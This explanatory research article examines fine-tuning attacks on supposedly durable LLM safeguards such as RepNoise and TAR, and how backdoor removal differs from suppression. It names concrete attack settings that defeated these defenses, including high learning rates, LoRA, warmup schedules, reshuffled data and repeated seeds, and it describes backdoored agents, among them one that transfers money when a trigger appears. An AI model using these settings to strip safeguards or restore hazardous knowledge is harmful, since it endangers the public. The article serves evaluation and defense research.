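# Adaptive fine-tuning attacks on safeguards claimed to be durable, and what they mean for backdoor removal

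## What durability means and how a fine-tuning attack tests it

A durable safeguard is a safety property of a language model that later changes to the model cannot remove, or can remove only with much more effort. Durability matters most for open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and watch for abuse. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that these controls no longer apply once other people have the model, so any remaining protection must be built into it. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a few steps of further training can be enough to undo this. Several research groups have therefore proposed training methods meant to make safeguards more durable, and other researchers have attacked the resulting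 models.

Backdoor removal raises a closely related problem. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Several methods aim to remove backdoors, and people who use them, like people who add safeguards, hope the change will survive any later training.

### The parts of a fine-tuning run

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces for a given input. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a small, specialized collection of data. For example, a company that wants a model to answer customer complaints could download an open model and fine-tune it on 6,400 old conversations in which its staff replied well.

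Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of, say, 64 conversations, measures how badly the model predicts the staff's replies, and works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would make that error grow fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One pass through the company's data takes a hundred steps. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates, and the formula shows the simplest one. AdamW, a common choice for language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale each weight's step separately.

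If the learning rate is too low, the company's hundred steps barely change the model, and if it is too high, training usually diverges, which means the error rises sharply and the model may be ruined. Most runs therefore follow a schedule that varies the rate over time, and many schedules begin with warmup, in which the rate climbs gradually from near zero. According to the experiments in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), the main benefit of warmup is that the network can then tolerate a higher rate than it otherwise would. When an attack on a protected model fails, the safeguard may have held, or the run may simply have diverged because it lacked warmup.

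The company must also decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, an alternative that needs fewer resources. It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose product the model adds to the frozen ones. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 16 adjusts 131,072. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends a learning rate for LoRA roughly ten times that for full fine-tuning, and notes that people often forget to raise the rate when they switch. An evaluator who forgets runs a weak attack and may wrongly credit the defense for the attack's failure.

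The same procedure becomes a fine-tuning attack if someone replaces the customer conversations with a few thousand harmful requests and answers that comply with them.

### Durable against whom?

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the model's weights cannot remove it, or if removing it this way is significantly harder. The natural comparison for "harder" is a reference model, which is the same model without the defense, under the same attack. If the undefended model turns harmful after 100 steps and the defended one after 2,000, the defense has made the attack take twenty times as long, which may be enough against some attackers but not others.

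Developers answer that question in advance by stating a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Qi and colleagues compare a threat model to the rating of a burglar-proof safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes, so a thief who opens it with explosives has not shown the rating to be false. The developers of RepNoise and TAR, two of the best-known defenses, similarly limited their claims to attackers who fine-tune, which excludes other ways of editing weights.

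Even that restricted space is large. Qi and colleagues specify each attack on TAR with seven settings: the dataset, the learning rate, its schedule, the optimizer, the number of steps, the batch size, and whether the attacker trains all the weights or only a small added set. Three options for each would give 2,187 different attacks, not counting repeat runs with different random seeds.

The attacker's goal needs spelling out as well. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, require the attacked model to comply with harmful requests and still keep its general ability, because a model that has lost its fluency is of little use to anyone, criminals included. This requirement is a utility constraint. With it, one can write down what a claim of durability is about. Let $\theta_D$ be the weights that the defender releases, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attacks that the threat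 model allows, and $a(\theta_D)$ the model that attack $a$ produces. If $H$ measures harmfulness and $U$ general ability, the relevant quantity is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; H\big(a(\theta_D)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U\big(a(\theta_D)\big) \ge u_{\min}$$

Nobody can compute this maximum. Researchers try some of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$ and report the most harmful model they obtain, but an attack they did not try may produce a more harmful one. A test can therefore make a safeguard look more durable than it is, but is unlikely to make it look less durable. Researchers also choose the floor $u_{\min}$. A high floor disqualifies many attacks and makes the safeguard look more durable, while a low floor counts attacks as successful even when they leave the model barely usable.

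All this describes the worst case. Qi and colleagues also consider the average case, which is whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident. They accept that a defense that helps only in the average case still has value, provided its developers state that limit.

### The attacker moves second

Carlini and colleagues argue that every defense should be tested against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defense works and designs the attack to defeat it. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defense can stay secret. That assumption is even less reasonable for open-weight models, because the attacker has the protected weights and can often read the paper describing the defense.

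This attacker also has the advantage of moving second. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then inspects the finished model and chooses the data, training objective, optimizer, schedule and number of steps. Even if the defender trains for longer, the attacker can choose a larger budget, because the defender has to stop training to release the model. If an attempt fails, the attacker loses some computing time but can try again from the original download, while the defender cannot recall the released copies to repair them. One working attack refutes a claim of security, whereas the defender must show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

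That observation came out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that a leading conference had accepted in 2018 and, keeping to each defense's own threat model, broke six completely and one partially. Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen newer defenses they selected, almost all of which had come with such tests. A common fault was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses of language models against malicious prompts, and their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the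 time against most of them. A few approaches have survived, notably training a classifier on adversarial examples, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds none that is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice. Among other checks, Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that evaluators plot an attack's success against the number of iterations and confirm that doubling the number does not raise it. They saw few realistic threat models in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

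Zloczower and colleagues apply this check to fine-tuning, where the iterations are training steps. Extra iterations against a classifier refine one altered picture without changing the classifier, but extra training steps keep changing the model and may damage its general ability while they restore the harmful behavior, so the plot has to show both harmfulness and general ability. A flat curve shows only that this particular attack has stopped making progress, and another learning rate or dataset might still get further.

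### Backdoors, suppression and removal

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker slips altered examples into the training data, and the finished model then assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture that contains a trigger, such as a small patch, but treats other pictures normally. Backdoors in language models can be much more elaborate. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model that operates software tools to transfer money whenever an internet address from a certain range appeared in its input.

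The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. Huang and colleagues also measure the share of trigger-free inputs on which the behavior appears. Their planted backdoors produced it on about 100 percent of triggered inputs and 0 percent of trigger-free ones, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to find them.

A treatment that brings the attack success rate down to zero has stopped the behavior, but it may have either suppressed or removed it. Suppression leaves whatever produces the behavior in the weights. Removal means that it is gone, so restoring the behavior takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Researchers do not always distinguish between the two. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate fell from 0.95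 to 0.01, which is consistent with either, and describes this result first as backdoor removal and a few lines later as suppression.

Some evidence suggests that suppression is common. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) distinguishes a backdoor's existence from its activation. It measures existence by how closely the backdoor's effects inside a treated model resemble those in the original backdoored model. The resemblance stayed high across various defenses, even where the behavior had become rare. Huang and colleagues trained models to name a known trigger and then decline the malicious action, and the models stopped taking the action but still recognized the trigger. In another model, whose behavior was back to normal, they still saw traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers. Such traces suggest suppression, but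 a leftover pattern might be inert, and observing it does not show how easily the behavior would return.

A reactivation test measures that directly, by training the treated model further and watching the attack success rate. Let $C(M)$ be the number of training steps on triggered examples that model $M$ needs before the rate reaches some fixed level, say 90 percent. Then removal predicts

$$C(M_{\text{treated}}) \approx C(M_{\text{never backdoored}})$$

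and suppression predicts a much smaller number on the left. If a fresh model needed 400 steps to acquire the behavior and the treated one relapsed after 20, the treatment would have left most of the backdoor in place. Intermediate results are possible, and they would point to partial removal. The comparison is indispensable, because enough training on triggered examples will teach the behavior to almost any model. Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular data, uses a similar yardstick: *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one that developers retrained from scratch without those data.

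### From safeguards to removed backdoors

A developer who adds a safeguard or removes a backdoor has made an unwanted behavior disappear, and the test of durability is whether further training brings it back. An attacker fine-tuning a safeguarded model wants the harmful behavior and will look for training settings that restore it. After a backdoor is removed, the threat is any later training that revives the triggered behavior, even if that wasn't its purpose.

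Some of that training may be hostile. An attacker who has triggered examples and control over the weights could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model, so a relapse under hostile training is alarming mainly to the extent that it takes less effort than a fresh installation. The company with its 6,400 customer conversations, by contrast, has no triggered examples and no wish to revive the backdoor, and a model that never had the backdoor would not acquire it from such data. If the planted behavior reappears after that training, part of the backdoor must have survived the treatment, and the company would have little reason to look for it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test both cases in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* by retraining treated models either on the data that first produced the bad behavior or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

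The parallel is imperfect in other ways. The knowledge that a safeguard suppresses usually comes from the model's original training, while a backdoor can be a narrow association that someone added late, and it may be easier to erase. But whoever planted the backdoor acted before the defender and could have designed it to withstand removal. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the user of a suspect model also knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off, and so cannot measure an attack success rate. Evidence about removal therefore has to come from models in which researchers planted the backdoor themselves, as Hubinger and colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

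## How the defenses work and what their developers tested

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes safety training as a thin wrapper around abilities that remain in place, which would explain why a short fine-tuning run can remove it. In 2024, two research groups published defenses meant to be harder to remove. RepNoise tries to destroy the internal patterns a model could use to produce a harmful answer. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during the defender's training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail.

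### RepNoise

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) start from evidence that safety training leaves the activations for harmful text largely intact and only teaches the model to avoid using them. An attacker then has little to do except get the model to use them again. The researchers therefore designed RepNoise to scramble the activations for harmful text.

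They applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model from Meta, using 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers. Each question came with one answer that complies and one safe answer, such as a refusal. A training step goes like this:

1. The model reads a batch of harmful answers and a batch of safe ones. The software masks the question, which both versions share, so that only the answers count.
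2. At every layer, the software measures how far the activations for the harmful answers are from random noise.
3. At every layer, it also measures how badly those activations predict the harmful answers.
4. It changes the weights to bring the harmful activations closer to noise and make the harmful answers harder to predict, while keeping the safe answers easy to predict.

The loss, which training tries to lower, has one term for each of these aims:

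$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the prediction error on safe answers, $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is the distance between the harmful activations and Gaussian noise, and $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the prediction error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases this last error. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms and were 1 and 0.001 in the main experiments.

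The ascent term was essential despite its tiny weight. Rosati and colleagues scored the models' answers with a classifier, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful. Without the ascent term, even a weak attack brought the score to 0.77, worse than the 0.47 of an undefended model. When only the noise term was removed, the defense still worked against a weak attack, but a strong one raised the score to 0.71, compared with 0.12 for the full method.

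The theoretical argument for RepNoise is that fine-tuning has nothing to build on if a model's activations $Z$ carry no information about a harmful text $X$. The RepNoise paper proves, in a simplified model of training, that minimizing the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ minimizes the chance of reaching harmful weights. A real training run only reduces this quantity for the examples it uses. To test how much information remained, the developers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a question and answer are harmful. In an earlier version of RepNoise with $\beta = 4$, the probe became significantly less accurate. At $\beta = 0.001$, the setting used for the main results, its accuracy fell by only 0.003 on average, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that the harmful knowledge survived, because recognizing harmful text is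 a different ability from writing it. But it gives little support to the idea that RepNoise removed the information rather than making it harder to use.

### What the RepNoise developers found

The main test covered six attacks, which fine-tuned the model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples at each of three learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$. The undefended model ended with harmfulness scores from 0.47 to 0.74, while the RepNoise model stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Qi and colleagues summarize this as the model still refusing over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. But the published figures are average classifier scores, from which we can't calculate the share of questions the model refused. The results were similar when a GPT-4-class model rated the answers from 1 to 5, with the attacked RepNoise model scoring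 1.81 and the attacked undefended model 4.27.

In these six attacks, the defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker used. The authors call this the best case for the defense, but the overlap mattered little within BeaverTails. When they trained the defense on half the examples and attacked with the other half, the score reached at most 0.12. Leaving whole categories of harm out of the defense's training data also made little difference. The defense barely affected general ability, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falling from 46 to 45 percent. However, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered in full dropped from 88 to 71 percent.

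The developers also looked for attacks that work, and found several.

| Attack on the RepNoise model | Harmfulness score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.05 |
| 10,000 BeaverTails examples, learning rate $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.12 |
| 10,000 BeaverTails examples, learning rate $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.74 |
| 100 BeaverTails examples, 25 passes | 0.06 |
| 100 HEx-PHI examples, 25 passes | 0.74 |

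The third row shows that the defense is vulnerable to high learning rates. Rates above $8 \times 10^{-4}$ ruined the model's text, but a wide range of rates below that still works for the attacker. A second pass through the 10,000 examples was also enough to overcome the defense at rates of $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and above.

The last two rows differ only in the data. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful questions, similar to BeaverTails but with different sources and formatting and some new categories. That small difference was enough to defeat the defense. When the developers extended the defense with 230 other HEx-PHI examples, the same attack scored 0.01. So RepNoise can protect against a type of data that the defender has collected, but the defender has to predict which type the attacker will use.

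The results also depended on the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of a training run. With one seed the defense withstood three passes at $8 \times 10^{-5}$, but with another it failed after one pass. The authors say they left averages over seeds out of the main results because of this sensitivity.

### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) mainly addresses a different danger, that of a model supplying expert knowledge for building weapons. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), suppresses knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons and is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring it. Tamirisa and colleagues measured success on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for such knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent.

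TAR has two stages. The first, Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token of the hazardous text and trains the model's activations to line up with those vectors:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}}\Big[1 - \big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\, r(x)\big)\big|\Big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the hazardous text, $h_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations for a passage $x$ under weights $\theta$, and $r(x)$ is the random vectors. The cosine is close to 1 or −1 when the activations and the random vectors lie along the same line, so minimizing the first term scrambles the activations. The second term is the ordinary prediction error on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$, the text the model should still handle. On its own, this stage lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's biosecurity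 score from 70.5 percent to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 59.4 percent on average.

The second stage is where the simulated attacks come in. It consists of an inner loop, which plays the attacker, inside an outer loop, which plays the defender:

1. Starting from the current weights, the software runs a 64-step fine-tuning attack on hazardous text.
2. At intervals along the way, it stops to check the partly attacked model on hazardous passages that the attack did not train on, and works out which weight changes would make that model less able to predict them.
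3. It discards the attacked model, goes back to the weights from before the attack, and applies the changes there, along with others that preserve general ability.
4. It starts the next round from the new weights. For each domain, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

Step 3 contains a shortcut. An exact calculation would trace how each starting weight affects the outcome of the whole attack, which costs too much in a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement and applies the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original one. The full objective is

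$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta); \mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

$\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model that results from one of them. The tamper-resistance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, is low when that model still lacks the knowledge the defense targets. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ penalizes lost performance on ordinary text and any change in the model's activations on that text. The two weights $\lambda$ were 4 and 1.

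The developers first tried the obvious choice for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, the attacker's prediction error with the sign reversed. The model learned to make that error explode in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then quickly recovered. They switched to entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next tokens. Maximizing entropy at points throughout the simulated attack eventually blocked progress at every step.

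### What the TAR developers found

The first version of the paper, from August 2024, reports tests against 28 adversaries, each a different combination of data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size and fine-tuning method. Most ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. Qi and colleagues later re-examined the claim made in this version. A later version reports 26 adversaries in biosecurity.

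In biosecurity, the TAR model scored 24.0 percent before the attacks and 31.3 percent on average after them. In cybersecurity, its score rose from 26.3 to 29.5 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for the undefended model. TAR also weakened general knowledge, lowering accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU by about 12 percentage points in both domains, far more than RepNoise did. The model could still be customized for harmless uses. Training it on economics for 800 steps raised its accuracy in that subject by 7.5 points without restoring the biosecurity knowledge.

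The resistance also lasted much longer than the simulated attacks used in training, which had only 64 steps. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's prediction error stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed high to the end. Training against longer simulated attacks tended to make this plateau longer and higher.

The two adversaries that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, defeated TAR, as the authors state explicitly. The averages in their results table largely hide this. For example, if 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent and two restored it to 70 percent, the average would be about 28 percent. The defense would seem to have succeeded almost completely, but an attacker who had the model would keep the version that scored 70 percent. The later version of the paper also reports that TAR is weak against attacks with learning rates unlike those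 used in its training.

These failures are less surprising given the attacks used in training. The six used for biosecurity all changed every weight, shared the same optimizer and batch size, had no warmup, and ran at one of two learning rates. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that a developer could patch the LoRA weakness by adding LoRA attacks to the training set, and they had some evidence for this. An earlier TAR model had failed against attackers who trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. A 1,000-step attack of this kind brought that model's score to 63.9 percent. After they added a 64-step version to the training attacks, the same test yielded 24.7 percent. This is encouraging for a defender who can anticipate the attack, but it also shows how much the protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates.

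TAR did much less for refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to bypass safeguards succeeded an average of 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against the undefended Llama 3. The rate for a RepNoise model was 74.5 percent, but that model was built on the older Llama 2, so the undefended Llama 3 is not a proper baseline for it.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

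Most defenses of this kind are newer than RepNoise and TAR. Zloczower and colleagues reviewed fifteen, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorted them first by how they are meant to hinder an attacker. An attack is useful only if the resulting model is both harmful and capable, so a defender can try to prevent either one.

Anchoring defenses, which include RepNoise and TAR, are designed to keep the model from learning the harmful behavior. Self-destruction defenses let the harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a compliant but useless model.

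A rising harmfulness score means that an anchoring defense has failed, but with a self-destruction defense one must also check how the attack affected the model's abilities. The same check is necessary when the score is low. At three of the additional learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried, the attacked RepNoise model scored 0.00, and they flagged its output as disfluent. The attack failed because the model broke, so these scores don't show whether the model still contained the harmful information.

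### Four ways to model an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues also grouped the fifteen defenses into four templates by the mathematical form of their training objectives. All four build on an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}} = L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{tasks}}$, where $L_{\text{refuse}}$ is the error on refusals and $L_{\text{tasks}}$ is the error on ordinary tasks. The templates differ in how they represent the attack expected after release.

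**Robustness to bounded perturbations.** The defender looks for weights at which the model stays safe even if something disturbs it:

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{tasks}}(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

The disturbance $\delta$ can apply to the weights or the activations, and $\Delta$ is the set of disturbances the defender allows for. Training minimizes the loss under the worst disturbance in $\Delta$. Vaccine, for example, trains the model to refuse while perturbing its activations. VAA perturbs the weights and emphasizes whichever group of safety examples the model is currently doing worse on. Both assume that the attacker will not move the model much further than the disturbances in $\Delta$ do, but an attacker can do so by taking more or larger steps.

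**Removal of harmful information.** This is RepNoise's template, and the one closest in spirit to backdoor removal:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha\, R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}) - \beta\, L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is the error on harmful answers, which training increases, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes any useful structure left in the activations for the harmful dataset $D_{\text{harm}}$. The defender assumes that an attacker needs the same representations that $D_{\text{harm}}$ exposed. RepNoise failed on HEx-PHI because that assumption did not hold there.

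**Look-ahead to a simulated attack.** The defender runs an attack and trains on the result:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}})$$

$\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack, and $R$ penalizes whatever the defender does not want in that model. TAR is one of these methods and simulates 64 steps. Booster simulates a single harmful step and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss, so that such steps have less effect. CTRAP also simulates one step, but trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation, which makes it a self-destruction defense. These methods rely on real attacks resembling the simulated ones closely enough for the protection to carry over.

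**Coupling harmful learning to loss of ability.** The last template does without a simulated attack and ties the two kinds of learning together directly:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}, D_{\text{tasks}})$$

$D_{\text{tasks}}$ usually consists of ordinary tasks, and $L_{\text{couple}}$ rewards a link between them and the harmful data. SEAM trains the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks to point in opposing directions, so that training the model to give better harmful answers should make its answers worse in general. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, and undoing this habit is meant to damage the model's ability to follow instructions. However, the defender can build this link only into the weights at release, and further training changes those weights.

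Zloczower and colleagues conclude that each template protects against a limited set of assumptions about the attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection afterwards. This is true, but it doesn't tell us how soon a defense will fail. TAR's plateau lasted more than fifteen times as long as its simulated attacks, so a defense can generalize well beyond the attacks in its training objective. How far it generalizes has to be measured, so they tested six of the defenses under longer training. Their 72 runs included no defense from the removal template.

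### How far a developer's own test can go

Developers are well placed to show that a defense has some effect. They can run identical attacks on defended and undefended models, remove one component of the defense at a time, and measure how much general ability the model loses. The RepNoise and TAR papers do all of this, and they show that both methods stopped some attacks that defeated earlier defenses. The failures they report are even stronger evidence, because developers have no motive to invent them.

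Their successes are harder to interpret, partly because developers tried far more settings for the defense than for the attack. Rosati and colleagues chose RepNoise's settings from a grid of 630 combinations (five values of $\alpha$, six of $\beta$, seven learning rates and three training lengths). Their main table reports how the chosen combination performed against six attacks. An attacker could run a similar search against the finished model.

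The TAR developers tested far more widely, but they did not keep the tests separate from the design work. They settled on many of the 28 adversaries early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions. They then trained against a short version of at least one of these attacks. This is a sensible way to build a defense, but it means that the final score partly measures how well the developers repaired weaknesses they already knew about, and an outsider's attack may expose others.

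Qi and colleagues also note that the original RepNoise code did not shuffle the fine-tuning data and had the model always choose its most likely next token. Repeating an attack therefore gave exactly the same result each time, which made results easy to reproduce but hid how much they depended on chance. An attacker can shuffle the data and try again, and the defenses often failed when Qi and colleagues did little more than that.

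## Independent reruns with small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues released their re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR in December 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It started this line of work, and other researchers have since tried longer attacks, automated searches over attack settings, and similar tests on models treated to remove backdoors.

The study is informative because the researchers changed so little. They attacked the two development teams' released models using only fine-tuning, mostly within the settings the defenses were claimed to withstand. They also checked with both teams that they had implemented the methods correctly. They chose RepNoise and TAR because both came with a clear threat model and an open account of known failures, so the two may not be typical of other defenses.

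TAR's developers had released two versions of their biosecurity model. At their request, the attacks described here used the second, v2.

### The same attack, run again

Qi and colleagues added shuffling to the RepNoise attacks, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The developers' published scores fell within the range of the new results, and the code reproduced the published scores when shuffling was off. But at two of the three learning rates, $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five models scored almost as high as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

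The TAR code did include an instruction to shuffle the data, but a library function that ran afterwards could restore a fixed order or override the user's seed. The researchers shuffled the data beforehand to avoid this, then ran three of the developers' 1,000-step attacks five times each. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on WMDP's biology questions to about 45 percent. Again, the reported numbers were plausible outcomes, but for all three attacks, the best of the five runs passed 60 percent. Before any attack, the TAR model scores around 25 percent, and the undefended Llama 3 scores about 71 percent.

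An attacker can rerun an attack and keep the best result. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose a defense stops four runs out of five, so that $p = 0.2$. An attacker will then succeed at least once about 67 percent of the time with five attempts, and about 89 percent of the time with ten. The defense still makes the attacker need five runs on average instead of one. But each of these attacks on TAR took only 1,000 steps on four GPUs, so a fivefold increase in compute is unlikely to deter a determined attacker.

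The formula also shows that a single failed attack is weak evidence that a defense works. Even five failures in a row leave a lot of doubt, because an attack that works 45 percent of the time will fail five times running in about one case in twenty. Evaluators would therefore need more than five runs to show that a defense is reliable, though five were enough to show that these two are not.

In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that the outcome of a 1,000-step attack varies with the order of the examples. Their explanation is that the orders in their original tests were a subset of those used to train TAR, so they had tested the defense on sequences it had already been trained to resist. They say the plateau in the attacker's loss holds consistently for 500 steps, and they now claim resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning rather than thousands. Their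 new biosecurity tests consist of 26 attacks of 500 steps, each run with three seeds, and leave the model at 35.2 percent on average, up from 31.3 percent in the first version.

### Standard training software

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own training code for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's widely used fine-tuning trainer. The attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became generally more stable and more successful.

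A mistake in the original attack may be part of the reason, at least for RepNoise. Training examples differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens, which it should ignore when it measures the model's error. The RepNoise code counted these tokens and those of the question, so part of each training step went into predicting them instead of the harmful answers. This probably weakened the attack. Qi and colleagues counted only the answer tokens.

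Because of this correction, the paper's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trainer. The paper describes the trainer as the only difference between the two sets of runs, but its appendix lists others. Besides treating padding differently, the new runs sampled the model's answers during the harmfulness test, whereas the original code always took the most likely next token. The comparison does show that a competent version of the same attack defeats RepNoise, whichever of these changes had the largest effect.

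The appendix reports two further problems with the RepNoise experiments. About 75 percent of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Because BeaverTails contains repeated questions with conflicting safety labels, some of the examples selected as harmful may not have been harmful. To check whether these problems affected their own conclusion, Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defense's training data. RepNoise still made no significant difference in tests with this new data.

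A bug in an attack is easy to overlook because the defense passes its tests, so its developers have no obvious reason to look for one. A bug in the defense will usually make it fail, and the developers will then look for the cause.

### Schedule and fine-tuning method

Qi and colleagues next changed the attack's settings. In one of the developers' attacks on TAR, the learning rate rose over the first 30 steps and then stayed constant. This attack gave very different results from run to run and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warmup to 100 steps and let the rate fall gradually afterwards, but kept the same peak learning rate, data, batch size and number of steps. The new attack recovered most of the model's biology score every time, and did so even more consistently with the Hugging Face trainer. They estimated that it needed the same amount of computing as the original.

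| Attack on TAR v2 | Developers' result | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| No warmup, smaller batches | No recovery | Best run above 60% |
| No warmup | About 45% | Best run above 60% |
| 30-step warmup | No recovery | Best run above 60%, but some runs fail |
| No warmup, LoRA | Defense largely broken | Defense largely broken |
| 100-step warmup, then a falling rate | Not tested | Reliable recovery |

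The LoRA attack differs from the one in the second row only in which weights it trains. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported that LoRA defeats their defense, so the rerun confirmed a published failure. Qi and colleagues object that the original paper gave this failure little weight in its security claims. If the threat model allows LoRA, an attacker will use it, and may even save money, since they estimate that the LoRA attack took about a fifth less computing than full fine-tuning. The attack worked even though it used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, while the usual advice is to raise the rate about tenfold for LoRA.

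The attacked models' recovery on WMDP shows that TAR had not made the knowledge inaccessible. These results measure only WMDP performance, so they leave open whether an attacker would end up with a generally capable assistant.

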